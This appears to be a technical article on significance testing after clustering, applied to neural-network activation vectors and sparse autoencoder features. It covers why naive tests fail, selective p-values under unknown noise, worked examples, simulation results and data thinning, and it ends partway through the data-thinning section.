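# Significance tests for clusters of neural network features when the noise level is unknown

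## Clustered model features, and why an ordinary test on them fails

A significance test after clustering checks whether groups that an algorithm found in a data set differ by more than chance would produce. The question comes up in interpretability research, the study of how neural networks work internally. When a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token (a word or a piece of a word). Researchers collect thousands of these vectors, run a clustering algorithm on them, and interpret the resulting groups as kinds of content that the network represents differently. They then usually want a p-value, the probability that clusters at least this far apart would appear if the data held no groups.

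Standard two-sample tests go badly wrong here because they assume that somebody fixed the two groups before seeing the data, whereas a clustering algorithm forms its groups by putting distant observations into different clusters. Double dipping is the statisticians' term for using the same data both to choose a question and to answer it. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, trace concern about the practice to the 1940s and quote Leo Breiman, who called it "a quiet scandal in the statistical community" in 1992.

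Genomics motivates much of the recent work on the clustering version of the problem. Biologists cluster cells by gene expression and then test the clusters for differences in the same genes. Gao, Bien and Witten (2022) note in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* that Seurat, a popular software package for such data, has a function that does this. The statistical problem is the same when tokens replace cells and the coordinates of an activation vector replace genes.

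### What the rows of the data matrix can be

A clustering algorithm groups the rows of a matrix with n rows and p columns. In interpretability work, the rows can represent different things.

The most direct choice is to cluster activation vectors, one per token, sentence or prompt. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) sorts token vectors into 1,000 clusters and whole-input summary vectors into 50, and uses the average of each cluster as a "concept vector". *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) builds a taxonomy of reasoning mechanisms from the activations of whole sentences. It clusters them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a fixed set. The set is deliberately small, between 5 and 50 directions, and its size represents the number of distinct mechanisms the researchers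 expect a model to use.

A sparse autoencoder often has many thousands of features, each active on few inputs, and researchers cluster the features themselves. They can represent each feature as a row of data in two natural ways. One is its decoder direction, the vector that the autoencoder adds to the reconstruction when the feature is active. This row has one column per coordinate of the layer. The other is its activation pattern, which records how strongly the feature fires on each of many inputs. This row has one column per input, and most of its entries are zero.

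In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) grouped about 16,000 features from one middle layer of the language model Gemma-2-2b in two ways. One method grouped features that tended to fire within the same block of 256 tokens, across 50,000 documents. With the number of groups set to two, it produced one group active on code and mathematics and another active on English text, which the researchers call "lobes". The other method grouped the features by the angles between their decoder directions. In a separate search, the researchers clustered the differences between pairs of vectors, hoping that each cluster would correspond to one relation, such as the step from a country to its capital. On decoder directions, that search at first found mostly noise.

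A row can be even further removed from the network. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, organise the features of a small model, SmolLM2, by embeddings of their written explanations. Clusters formed this way are primarily clusters of explanations.

In all of this work, researchers label clusters as concepts, lobes or mechanisms of reasoning. If the algorithm has only split one homogeneous cloud in two, the label refers to a category the model does not have, and every later explanation that relies on it contains the same mistake.

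### k-means and hierarchical clustering

K-means is one of two clustering algorithms that recur in the literature on testing. The user chooses the number of clusters, K. The usual procedure, Lloyd's algorithm, starts with K observations as provisional centres. It assigns every observation to its nearest centre, replaces each centre with the average of the observations assigned to it, and repeats these two steps until no assignment changes. Each round lowers the total squared distance between observations and their cluster centres. Since the total spread of the data is fixed, this increases the spread between clusters.

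Agglomerative hierarchical clustering starts with n clusters of one observation each and repeatedly merges the two least dissimilar clusters until one remains. The user then cuts the resulting tree to get K clusters. A rule called the linkage defines the dissimilarity between two clusters when either holds more than one observation. Average linkage, for instance, uses the mean dissimilarity over all pairs of observations with one member in each cluster.

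Both algorithms return the number of clusters requested, even when the data contain no groups. Chen and Gao (2026), in *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance*, open with a data set of two true groups on which k-means has to find three clusters, so it splits one of the true groups down the middle. A study that requests 1,000 clusters risks the same error if there are fewer than 1,000 true groups, and nobody knows the true number.

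### The data model and the two null hypotheses

To say what a false cluster is, one needs a model of the data. The tests in the following sections share this one:

Xᵢ ~ N(μᵢ, Σ) for i = 1, …, n, with independent rows.

Row i is drawn from a Gaussian distribution around its own true mean μᵢ, an unknown vector of p numbers. All rows share the same covariance Σ, which describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. In the simplest case the noise is isotropic, Σ = σ²I, so all coordinates have the same variance and are uncorrelated. Rows in the same true group have the same μᵢ, but the model does not assume that groups exist.

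"Noise" here means the variation among inputs of one kind. It cannot be measurement error, because a network produces the same activation vector whenever it receives the same input, unless randomness is added deliberately. Independence is also a strong assumption. For example, the pairwise differences used by Li and colleagues share endpoints by construction.

Now let A and B be two of the clusters that the algorithm returned. Write μ̄(A) for the average of the true means μᵢ over the rows in A, and μ̄(B) likewise. The equal-means null is

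H0: μ̄(A) = μ̄(B).

The common-mean null is stronger:

H0': μᵢ = μⱼ for all rows i and j in A and B together.

H0' implies H0, but H0 does not imply H0'. Suppose the data are one-dimensional, half of the rows in A have true mean −1 and the other half +1, and every row in B has true mean 0. The true means average 0 in both clusters, so H0 holds but H0' is false. Rejecting H0' therefore supports a weaker conclusion than rejecting H0, namely that the rows in the two clusters do not all share one mean. The difference could in principle be within a cluster rather than between the two.

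Yun and Barber (2023), in *Selective inference for clustering with unknown variance*, needed the stronger hypothesis, H0', because an unknown noise level has to be estimated from the spread of observations around their own cluster average. Under H0 alone, that spread can include real differences among the true means inside the cluster, which cannot be separated from noise using the data. H0' rules out those differences, so the spread reflects only noise.

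The naive test is any standard two-sample test applied to clusters A and B as if they had been fixed before seeing the data. When the noise is isotropic with known standard deviation σ in each coordinate, the test statistic is the distance between the two cluster averages. For fixed groups satisfying H0, this distance follows the distribution of σ√(1/|A| + 1/|B|) · χₚ, where |A| and |B| are the cluster sizes and χₚ is the length of a vector of p independent standard Gaussian numbers. The p-value is the probability, under this distribution, of a distance at least as large as the observed one.

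When Σ is unknown, the standard test is Hotelling's T², the multivariate version of the squared t statistic. It divides by a covariance estimated within the groups and needs at least p + 2 rows across the two groups. The activation vectors of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, have 1,536 coordinates, so the test would need at least 1,538 rows unless the dimension were reduced first. Both tests are exact under the model above when the groups are fixed in advance, with H0' as the null for T².

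### One Gaussian cut at its median

A short calculation with 100 draws from a single one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation σ shows the failure. All the draws have the same true mean, so H0 and H0' both hold for any two groups of them. Splitting the draws at the median gives a lower and an upper half of 50 each, and k-means with K = 2 splits such data in nearly the same way.

The upper half of a Gaussian has its average at √(2/π) σ, or 0.80σ, above the centre. The lower half has its average 0.80σ below. The gap between the halves is therefore 1.60σ. Within each half the variance is (1 − 2/π)σ² = 0.36σ², so the standard deviation is 0.60σ. The two-sample t statistic divides the gap by the within-group spread times √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2:

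t = 1.60σ / (0.60σ × 0.2) ≈ 13.

For 98 degrees of freedom the p-value lies far below 10⁻²⁰, and there are no groups in the data.

| 100 draws from one Gaussian | Two groups of 50 fixed in advance | Lower and upper half |
|---|---|---|
| Typical gap between averages | 0.16σ | 1.60σ |
| Spread within each group | 1.00σ | 0.60σ |
| t statistic | between −2 and 2 in about 95% of samples | about 13 |

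Two errors inflate the test statistic. The gap is ten times its typical size for fixed groups, and the spread used to judge it is too small because the cut removed the far side of the distribution from each half. Knowing the true σ fixes only the second error. The statistic is then 1.60 / 0.2 = 8, which is still far beyond the usual thresholds for significance.

More data makes the problem worse, because the t statistic for n draws is roughly 1.32√n. With 10,000 tokens from a single Gaussian, it would be about 132. In many dimensions the clustering algorithm has even more freedom, because it can vary the direction of the cut as well as its position.

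The test uses the wrong standard of comparison. In fresh samples of 100 split the same way, the gap stays close to 1.60σ and varies by only about 0.12σ from sample to sample. A gap of 1.60σ is therefore ordinary for data split this way, and it looks extreme only when compared with gaps between groups chosen without looking at the data.

The naive test also fails in simulations with real clustering algorithms. Chen and Gao drew data in which every row had mean zero, under several covariance structures, with up to 200 rows and up to 100 dimensions, and split the rows into three clusters using k-means or average-linkage clustering. At the 5% level, the naive test rejected the true null in 85% to 100% of the replicates across the study. For k-means, the median rejection rate was 100% under every covariance structure.

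They also give an example on text embeddings, the closest thing in their paper to activation vectors. They took 75 reviews of birth-control drugs, all with ratings of 4 or less out of 10, and represented each by 20 numbers derived from a language model's embedding of it. K-means, set to find two clusters, split the reviews into groups of 41 and 34, and the naive p-value was 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁴. This is weaker evidence than the simulations, because unhappy reviewers of one class of drugs may not form a single group. But from the arithmetic above, we would expect a p-value of roughly this size even if they did.

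The problem is worst in data without any structure, but it also occurs in data with some. Neufeld and colleagues measured how often the classical 90% confidence interval for the difference between two clusters contains the true difference. It did so in 37% of simulated data sets with no signal, 86% with a medium signal, and 91% with a strong signal. When the true groups lie far apart, the algorithm finds the same groups nearly every time, so the selection hardly matters and the ordinary interval is about right.

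That helps little, for two reasons. First, researchers run a test because they do not know whether the signal is strong. Second, strong signals help only if K is no larger than the number of true groups. In Chen and Gao's three-cluster example, the data contain two real groups, but the naive test still almost always finds a significant difference between the two halves of a split group.

### Why held-out data does not help

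A common remedy for double dipping is to split the data in two. One clusters the first part, assigns each observation in the second part to the cluster it fits best, and runs the ordinary test on the second part only. The test appears valid because the second part played no role in forming the clusters.

The test still fails when the cut point comes from separate data. In the median example, suppose the cut point from the first 100 draws is used to split 100 new draws from the same Gaussian into an upper and a lower group. The upper group again averages about 0.80σ above the centre and the lower group about 0.80σ below it, the spread within each is again 0.60σ, and t is again about 13. This happens because each new draw's own value still determines its group.

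Gao and colleagues showed this on simulated data with 100 observations, two dimensions and no signal. They applied average-linkage clustering to the training half, then labelled each test observation using its three nearest neighbours in the training half. Across 2,000 such data sets, the p-values in the test half were still far too small, because the hypothesis being tested is about clusters A and B, and the test observations helped determine which observations belong to each cluster.

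The held-out test detects a real difference in averages, but this difference is not evidence of groups. For any cut through any set of points, draws above the cut have a higher average than draws below it, in this sample and in every future one.

This matters in practice because interpretability researchers routinely assign new observations to old clusters. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026), for example, describes a method that learns a codebook of concepts from training tokens and then assigns the tokens of each test input to the codebook. This is fine for describing new inputs, but a researcher who then tested whether the tokens in two such concepts have different mean activations would run into the same problem as in the median example, in more dimensions.

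For a split to be valid, its labels must come from information that is independent of the values under test. Data thinning achieves this when the noise level is known, by adding noise of a known distribution to split each observation into two independent parts. Li and colleagues partly met this requirement by forming their lobes from co-firing alone and then testing, against a baseline of shuffled labels, whether the lobes also separate in the space of decoder directions.

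### Selective type I error

An ordinary test at level α promises to reject a true null hypothesis with probability at most α. After clustering that promise needs rewording, because the hypothesis itself changes from one data set to the next: a new sample gives new clusters and so a new H0. The replacement is the selective type I error, the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis among the data sets on which the clustering returns the tested clusters. A test controls it if, for every level α between 0 and 1,

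P(reject H0 at level α | the clustering returns A and B) ≤ α whenever H0 is true.

The vertical bar means that, if we drew data repeatedly from the same model, we would count rejections only among the data sets on which the algorithm returns exactly A and B. A selective p-value is computed under this condition. In the median example, it would be based on comparing the gap of 1.60σ with the gaps in other samples that give the same two halves, and 1.60σ would not be unusual among them. The same definition applies with H0' in place of H0.

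Not every statistician accepts that the condition belongs there. A weaker goal is to be right often enough on average over all data sets and the selections they lead to. Neufeld and colleagues use an example to argue against settling for that. One candidate has a true value of 4, all the others have 0, and each is observed with noise of standard deviation 1. The analyst picks the candidate with the highest observed value and reports a 90% interval for its true value, widened by a Bonferroni correction for the number of candidates. Over 2,000 simulated data sets, the interval covers the true value 98% of the time, above the nominal 90%. Coverage is 100% when the analyst picks the right candidate but only 81% when the pick is wrong.

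So the errors are concentrated in exactly the cases where the selection was already wrong. In clustering, these are the cases where the algorithm has split one true group in two, which a test is meant to catch. The condition is also useful in practice, because a guarantee that only holds on average over selections does not readily yield a p-value for the particular pair of clusters being tested.

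Meeting the stricter guarantee means conditioning on the clusters, which discards part of the evidence in the data. Neufeld and colleagues concede that in some problems this requirement removes virtually all power, meaning the chance of detecting a difference that exists.

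## The test when the noise level is unknown but equal in every direction

Gao and colleagues developed the known-σ test, which is valid after clustering if the noise is isotropic and its standard deviation σ is known. It compares the distance between the two cluster averages with the same χ distribution as the naive test, but restricts that distribution to the truncation set, the distances at which the algorithm would have returned the same clusters. For activation vectors, σ is unknown, and the p-value is very sensitive to it.

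Take four observations in one dimension, at 0, 1, 5 and 6. Average linkage with K = 2 puts 0 and 1 in one cluster and 5 and 6 in the other, so the cluster averages are 5 apart. Now slide the two clusters towards each other without changing their shape. The algorithm returns the same clusters until the averages are 2 apart. At that distance the four points are evenly spaced. Any closer, and the two middle points are the nearest pair, so average linkage merges them first. The truncation set is therefore every distance above 2. With two observations in each cluster, the distance between the averages has the null distribution of σ|Z|, where Z is a standard Gaussian number, and the p-value is

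P(|Z| > 5/σ) / P(|Z| > 2/σ).

This is 0.00001 if σ = 1, 0.04 if σ = 2 and 0.19 if σ = 3.

Gao and colleagues prove that the p-value always rises with σ when the truncation set stays the same, because a larger σ moves probability towards larger distances. A plug-in estimate is one that a researcher computes from data and uses as if it were the true σ. An estimate below the true σ therefore produces false positives, and one above it hides real differences. Of the two obvious estimates, one is too low and the other is too high.

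### Spread within the clusters

For groups fixed in advance, the standard noise estimate measures how far observations lie from the average of their own group. With two clusters it is

σ̂²(within) = (sum of squared distances to the own cluster's average) / ((n − 2)p),

where p is the number of coordinates. When the algorithm has split one true group, this estimate is too small. In the example of one Gaussian cut at its median, the variance within each half is only 0.36σ².

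The truncation set in that example starts far out in the tail of the null distribution, where dividing the variance by 2.8 (1/0.36) raises the p-value to about the power 2.8. When the null is true, a valid p-value falls below 0.34 in 34% of samples, and 0.34 to the power 2.8 is about 0.05. By this rough calculation, a test that would reject a true null 5% of the time with the true σ rejects it about a third of the time with the within-cluster estimate, even though it still corrects for the clustering.

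In p dimensions, a single cut lowers the variance only in the direction of the cut, so the estimate, which averages over all coordinates, falls to 1 − 0.64/p of the true value. This is 0.68 for two dimensions and almost 1 for a thousand. The bias shrinks with p in this way only if the noise is equal in every direction. If a few directions carry most of the variance, the bias is closer to what the formula gives for a small p. More clusters mean more cuts, and each cut lowers the estimate further.

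For the four observations, the squared distances to the cluster averages sum to 1, so σ̂² = 1/2 and σ̂ = 0.71. The p-value is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is absurdly small for four numbers. This is partly due to bias, but the plug-in method also treats σ̂ as exact, although it has only two degrees of freedom here.

### Spread over the whole data set

The other obvious estimate ignores the clusters and measures every observation from the average of all n:

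σ̂²(overall) = (sum of squared distances to the overall average) / ((n − 1)p).

If all observations share one true mean, this estimate is right on average. Real groups inflate it, because it counts the distance between groups as noise. Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, give its exact expected value:

σ² + (1 / (2n(n − 1)p)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖²,

where the sums run over all rows i and j. For two equal groups at a distance δ, half of all pairs straddle the groups and each of those contributes δ². In large samples the estimate therefore tends to σ² + δ²/(4p).

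In two dimensions, groups 5σ apart raise the estimated variance to 4.1σ², which doubles the estimated standard deviation. In 50 dimensions, the same distance raises the standard deviation by only 6%. The sum covers every pair of rows, so groups outside A and B also inflate the estimate. If a researcher compares two neighbouring clusters in a data set with many distant ones, the estimated noise level would mostly reflect the distant clusters.

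The overall estimate is conservative. Gao and colleagues show that the selective type I error stays at or below α in large samples if the plug-in estimate is at least σ with a probability that tends to 1, because the p-value rises with σ. This condition must hold among the data sets on which the clustering returned A and B, which is hard to show for an estimate computed from the same data.

They avoid this problem by computing the estimate from a second, independent data set, or from half of the observations if there is no second set. Held-out data causes no trouble here because the estimate uses no cluster labels. They tested the approach on simulated data sets of 200 observations in ten dimensions from two true groups, using 100 observations for clustering and 100 for estimating σ. They made the algorithm find three clusters and kept 500 data sets in which the two tested clusters had equal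 true means. The p-values were larger than uniform ones, as the theory predicts.

In the four-point example the overall estimate is 26/3 = 8.7, so σ̂ = 2.9 and the p-value is 0.18.

### An estimate based on medians

Chen and Witten propose a third estimate, for data in which the groups differ in only a few coordinates. They subtract each column's median from its entries, square all n × p results, and divide the median of these squares by 0.455, the median of a squared standard Gaussian variable. If most entries contain only noise, the median falls among them, and the size of the other entries hardly affects the estimate.

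Their theory covers a close variant that skips the subtraction. It assumes that each true mean has at most s non-zero coordinates out of p, with s/p below a fixed constant smaller than 1/8. The expected relative error of the variance estimate is then at most a constant times the larger of 1/√(np) and s/p, however far apart the groups are, whereas the bias of the overall estimate grows with the square of the distance between the groups.

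A consistent estimate of σ controls the error rate correctly as p grows, provided that the probability of the observed clustering does not shrink to zero. In simulations with no true groups, where 150 observations in 2 to 100 dimensions were split into three clusters, both the median-based and the overall estimate kept the error rate at its nominal level.

The median-based estimate gives more power than the overall estimate when its assumption holds. Chen and Witten simulated 150 observations in ten dimensions from three equidistant groups, with at most one non-zero coordinate in each true mean. They measured conditional power, the rejection rate among data sets in which the tested clusters are true clusters. The test with the true σ had the most power, and the test with the median-based estimate had slightly less. The overall estimate gave lower power than both, especially when the groups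 were far apart. At the largest distance they tried, with σ = 1, the overall estimate is about 4.3 times the true variance by the formula above. The three tests ranked the same in 50 dimensions with group differences in five of them.

The median-based estimate relies on the assumption that the groups differ in only a few coordinates. Suppose instead that two equal groups differ by 5σ in every coordinate. After the subtraction, nearly every entry lies about 2.5σ from zero, so the median-based estimate of the variance is about 13.7σ², which is even further from the true σ² than the overall estimate of 7.25σ². Whether a difference is confined to a few coordinates also depends on the coordinate system. Rotating the data leaves the isotropic model and all distances unchanged, but it can spread a difference from one coordinate over all of them. For activation vectors, it would be necessary to check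 whether the groups differ in a few coordinates of the layer or in most.

The method fails completely on the activation patterns of sparse autoencoder features. More than half of the entries are zero, so the median of the squares is zero, and so is the noise estimate.

### A ratio in which the noise level cancels

Yun and Barber avoid choosing between these estimates by building a test statistic whose null distribution does not depend on σ, like Student's t-statistic for two groups fixed in advance. The difficult part is keeping that distribution free of σ after conditioning on the clusters.

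Write a and b for the numbers of rows in A and B, m = a + b for their total, and d for the difference between the two cluster averages. The test splits the data matrix X into three matrices that add up to X:

| | Row i in A | Row i in B | Row i in another cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| P₀X, difference between the clusters | (b/m) d | −(a/m) d | 0 |
| P₁X, deviations inside the clusters | Xᵢ − average of A | Xᵢ − average of B | 0 |
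| P₂X, everything else | average of A and B together | average of A and B together | Xᵢ |

P₀, P₁ and P₂ are projections onto mutually perpendicular spaces of dimension 1, m − 2 and n − m + 1. If the clusters were fixed in advance, isotropic Gaussian noise would make the three parts independent.

The test statistic compares the scatter between the clusters with the scatter inside them:

R = (m − 2) · ‖P₀X‖² / ‖P₁X‖²,

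where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The numerator contains the squared distance between the averages, ‖P₀X‖² = ‖d‖² ab/m. In one dimension, R is the square of the ordinary two-sample t statistic.

For fixed clusters under the common-mean null H0', ‖P₀X‖²/σ² and ‖P₁X‖²/σ² have χ² distributions with p and (m − 2)p degrees of freedom, respectively. Dividing the first by the second cancels σ, and R then follows an F distribution with p and (m − 2)p degrees of freedom, the standard distribution for a ratio of two independent variance estimates.

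To account for the clustering, Yun and Barber hold everything about the data fixed except R. They fix P₂X, the total scatter T = ‖P₀X‖² + ‖P₁X‖², and the directions of P₀X and P₁X, meaning each matrix divided by its own length. For each value r of the statistic, there is then exactly one possible data set:

x'(r) = √T · [ √(r/(m − 2 + r)) · P₀X/‖P₀X‖ + √((m − 2)/(m − 2 + r)) · P₁X/‖P₁X‖ ] + P₂X.

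As r grows, the two cluster averages move apart, and the observations in each cluster contract towards their average so that the total scatter stays at T. The known-σ test moves each cluster without changing its shape or spread. That is not possible here, because the spread within the clusters is now part of the evidence about σ.

Fixing T removes the dependence on σ. The ratio of two independent χ² variables is independent of their sum, so the total scatter gives no information about how it divides between the two parts. Under H0', P₀X and P₁X both have mean zero and the same noise in every direction, so their directions are also independent of their lengths. For fixed clusters, R therefore keeps its F distribution after all this conditioning.

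The last step is to condition on the clustering itself. Since r determines the data set, this only rules out some values of r. Let S' be the truncation set, the values of r for which the algorithm applied to x'(r) returns the observed clustering. Under H0', R follows the F distribution restricted to S', and the selective p-value is

P(F > R and F in S') / P(F in S').

The p-value is exactly uniform under H0', for any sample size. The test has less power than one with known σ because it has to condition on more of the data, and it requires all K clusters to come out the same, rather than only A and B.

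R can be computed once A and B have three rows between them, whereas Hotelling's T² would need at least 1,538 activation vectors from Qwen2.5-1.5B. The test can use so few rows only because it assumes isotropic noise, which makes every coordinate of every row evidence about σ. With 1,000 vectors of 1,536 coordinates in the two clusters, the second degrees of freedom would be 998 × 1,536, or about 1.5 million. The test would then be almost the same as if σ were known, which is reasonable only if the coordinates share one variance and are uncorrelated. In simulations by Yun and Barber, unequal variances raised the error rate even in two dimensions. Chen and Gao's method for an unknown covariance projects the data onto a single direction and then applies this same test.

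### Why equal averages are not enough

The F distribution requires all rows in a cluster to have the same true mean. If the means differ, ‖P₁X‖²/σ² follows a noncentral χ² distribution, whose noncentrality parameter is the sum of the squared distances between the true means μᵢ and their cluster's average true mean, divided by σ².

In the earlier example, H0 holds although half of the rows in A have mean −1 and half have mean +1, while every row in B has mean 0. With 20 rows in each cluster and σ = 1, the expected value of ‖P₁X‖² is 58, compared with 38 if all true means are equal. Rows with equal means and a variance of 1.53 would also give 58, so we cannot tell from the data which explanation is correct.

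H0' restricts only the m rows in A and B, and the rows in other clusters may have any means. The known-σ test does not need this restriction because it does not estimate the noise level from the scatter inside the clusters.

### Finding the truncation set

With two clusters, the known-σ truncation set S provides the new one directly. Every row then belongs to A or B, so P₂X contains only the overall average. Along the path x'(r), the clusters shrink while they move apart. If one enlarges the whole data set until the clusters have their original size again, all that remains is a rigid movement along the line between the averages, as in the known-σ test. An algorithm that ignores shifts and changes of scale returns the same clusters in both versions. So r belongs to S' exactly when the distance

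φ = √(r/(m − 2)) · ‖P₁X‖ · √(1/a + 1/b)

belongs to S. K-means and agglomerative clustering both meet the condition. Gao and colleagues had already worked out S for several linkages, and Chen and Witten for k-means.

For the four observations, a = b = 2, and the squared distance between the averages and the squared length of P₀X are both 25. P₁X has squared length 1, so R = 2 × 25 / 1 = 50. The known-σ truncation set begins at a distance of 2, which corresponds to r = 8. At r = 8, the formula for x'(r) gives the points −0.4, 1.9, 4.1 and 6.4, which are again evenly spaced and have the same total scatter as the original data.

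The F distribution here has 1 and 2 degrees of freedom, so P(F > r) = 1 − √(r/(r + 2)). The probability of exceeding 50 is 0.019, and the probability of exceeding 8 is 0.106. The selective p-value is their ratio, 0.18.

| Test on 0, 1, 5, 6 | Value used for σ | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Naive two-sample t-test | 0.71, with its uncertainty taken into account | 0.02 |
| Known-σ test with the within-cluster estimate | 0.71 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
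| Known-σ test with the overall estimate | 2.94 | 0.18 |
| Yun and Barber's test | none | 0.18 |

The difference between the two clusters is significant at the 5% level under the naive test. After accounting for the clustering, four points with a gap in the middle are weak evidence of two groups. The last two rows agree partly by chance, and the two methods' results can differ by several orders of magnitude on larger data sets.

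With more than two clusters, the argument about enlarging the data fails. The rows outside A and B stay where they are, so a change of scale would move them relative to the tested clusters. Yun and Barber estimate the p-value by simulation in this case. They work with the share of the scatter that lies between the clusters, z = R/(m − 2 + R), which is always between 0 and 1 and follows a beta distribution for fixed clusters. The procedure has four steps:

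1. Draw many values of z from a Gaussian distribution centred on the observed value and cut off at 0 and 1.
2. For each draw, construct the corresponding data set x'(r), run the clustering algorithm on it, and record whether it returns the observed clusters.
3. Weight each draw by the beta density divided by the density it came from.
4. Among the draws that return the observed clusters, compute the weighted share with z above the observed value.

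Drawing from the beta distribution would be simpler, but the observed value often lies so far in the tail that almost no draw would come near it. The draws therefore come from a Gaussian, and the weights correct for the difference between the two distributions, a technique called importance sampling. Yun and Barber tune the width of the Gaussian, aiming for about half of the draws to reproduce the clusters.

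They use 8,000 draws for each p-value, so testing one pair of clusters takes 8,000 runs of the clustering algorithm. This takes little time with 30 observations. Testing every pair among 1,000 clusters, the number in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, would take about four billion runs on a much larger data set. Restricting the test to the top split of a hierarchical tree avoids the simulation, because K = 2 there. This restricted version tests whether the data should be divided at all.

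Even with an exact truncation set, the p-value can be hard to compute, because both probabilities in it may be too small for ordinary software to calculate accurately, although their ratio is moderate. Yun and Barber therefore replace the F distribution with an approximation based on χ². *Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering* (2024), which extends the test to several pairs at once, adds a Gaussian approximation. It still reports a computational limitation, which it tentatively attributes to these tail probabilities, and lists better approximations as an open task.

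### Simulated error rates and power

Yun and Barber compared four methods on data sets of 30 observations in two dimensions, clustered with average linkage. They used their own test and three versions of the known-σ test, with σ set to its true value, the overall estimate or the within-cluster estimate. In 2,000 data sets without any groups, all the methods except the one using the within-cluster estimate gave uniform p-values for both K = 2 and K = 3. The within-cluster estimate gave p-values that were far too small, and the problem was worse for K = 3.

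The power simulation ran 500 trials on data with real groups, with K set to the true number of groups. The data had two groups, three groups at equal distances from each other, or three groups along a line. The distance between neighbouring groups ranged from 0 to 7 standard deviations. The test using the within-cluster estimate rejected most often, but it also rejected too often at distance 0, where every rejection is an error. The exact test had at least as much power as the test using the overall estimate throughout, with nearly equal power in some settings and clearly more in others.

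Yun and Barber leave open what decides between these outcomes. For two clusters and a large sample, an approximation of the tails gives a partial answer. Slide the clusters together rigidly until the algorithm would return something else, and let u be the resulting loss in between-cluster scatter as a share of the total scatter T. The negative logarithm of the p-value is then roughly

(np/2) · u with the overall estimate, and (np/2) · (−log(1 − u)) with the exact test.

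The two expressions differ by 5% at u = 0.1, but at u = 0.9 the exact test's expression is more than two and a half times as large as the other. When there are no true groups, random variation moves the clusters only slightly past the edge of the truncation set, so u is small and the two methods agree. The exact test gains most when the clusters are compact and could move a long way towards each other before the algorithm divided the data differently.

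These simulations give little evidence of how often the tests would detect groups among activation vectors. They used thirty observations in two dimensions, which is a very easy case to compute, and the clustering algorithm was given the right number of groups.

### Three tests on penguins

Yun and Barber also applied the methods to the bill and flipper lengths of Adelie, Chinstrap and Gentoo penguins. They standardised both measurements and clustered the birds with average linkage. They did not use the species labels in the clustering, so the labels provide an independent check on the p-values.

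| Clusters compared | Species | Exact test | Overall estimate | Within-cluster estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | not clearly separated | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 5 | different | 0.0045 | 0.13 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 and 5 | different | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0014 | 4.2 × 10⁻²² |

The result for clusters 1 and 5 depends on the noise estimate. The difference between them is not significant at the 5% level with the overall estimate, but it is with the exact test. It is also significant with the within-cluster estimate, but given the simulation results, that tiny p-value can't be trusted.

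Standardising explains part of the gap. It gives each column a variance of 1, so the overall estimate of σ² is 1 no matter how tightly each species clusters around its own mean. Standardising activation vectors before clustering them would have the same effect.

Three comparisons on one data set cannot establish an error rate. The data also do not satisfy the model exactly, because standardising equalises the total variance of the two measurements but not their variance within a species. The table does show that the methods differ enough to change conclusions on real data.

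Chen and Witten had used the median-based estimate on 165 female penguins, with bill depth in place of bill length. With only two coordinates, there is little reason to expect differences in only a small share of them. Even so, their p-values were large for clusters with the same mix of species and small for clusters of different species.

### What a rejection of H0' implies about H0

A researcher usually wants to conclude that the two clusters have different averages. Rejecting H0' does not guarantee this, because H0' can be false while H0 is true.

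In the power figures above, Yun and Barber count a rejection as correct unless A and B both lie inside the same true group. This includes rejections where one cluster mixes points from different groups.

Nevertheless, differences inside the clusters are not a likely cause of rejection. Suppose H0 holds but the true means vary within A or B. Along the path x'(r), the probability density of R is then the truncated F density multiplied by a factor proportional to

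exp(c · √((m − 2)/(m − 2 + r))).

The number c is positive when the observed deviations inside the clusters tend to point in the same direction as the true ones. The factor is then largest for small r, so R tends to be smaller than under H0' and the p-values tend to be larger. Usually c is positive, because an observed deviation is the true deviation plus noise. But it can be negative, because a clustering algorithm groups nearby observations, some of which may be close only because the noise cancelled a difference between their means. So a small p-value is normally evidence against H0 as well, but the 5% error rate is proven only for H0'.

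A large p-value is harder to interpret. When a cluster contains several true groups, their differences enter the denominator of R as if they were noise, which can hide a real difference between A and B. The p-value is also large whenever the data lie near the edge of the truncation set. This happened when Gao and colleagues applied the known-σ test to the penguins. Three pairs of clusters containing different species had p-values between 0.07 and 0.71, although the clusters looked far apart on the plot. A slightly smaller distance between the averages would have changed the clustering, so conditioning on the clustering removed most of the evidence.

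To test H0 itself, a researcher needs to estimate the noise level from other data. Gao and colleagues estimated σ from 58 penguins observed in 2009 and clustered 107 others from the two years before. If the 2009 birds belonged to several species, the estimate was too large, which reduces the test's power but does not cause false positives. With a neural network, a researcher can easily get new observations by running more text through it. The estimate would improve most if that text contained a single kind of content, but to choose such text, the researcher must already know what the network treats as one kind.

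## Splitting the data instead of conditioning on the clusters

Data splitting uses one part of the data to form the clusters and an independent part to compare them with an ordinary test. This avoids having to work out which other data sets would have given the same clusters. Splitting by rows does not work, because each held-out observation is then assigned to a cluster based on its own value. Data thinning and data fission instead split the information within each row, so every observation contributes to both parts.

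### Two noisy copies of every observation

Suppose the noise is isotropic with known standard deviation σ. Choose a split fraction e between 0 and 1, and for each row draw a vector Wᵢ of p independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance e(1 − e)σ². Data thinning replaces the row Xᵢ with two copies:

clustering copy: Uᵢ = eXᵢ + Wᵢ

test copy: Vᵢ = (1 − e)Xᵢ − Wᵢ

The copies add up to Xᵢ. Their means are eμᵢ and (1 − e)μᵢ, so any real groups are present in both, and their variances are eσ² and (1 − e)σ². Both copies contain Xᵢ, which contributes e(1 − e)σ² to their covariance. They also contain Wᵢ with opposite signs, which contributes −e(1 − e)σ². Their covariance is therefore zero, and because they are jointly Gaussian, they are independent.

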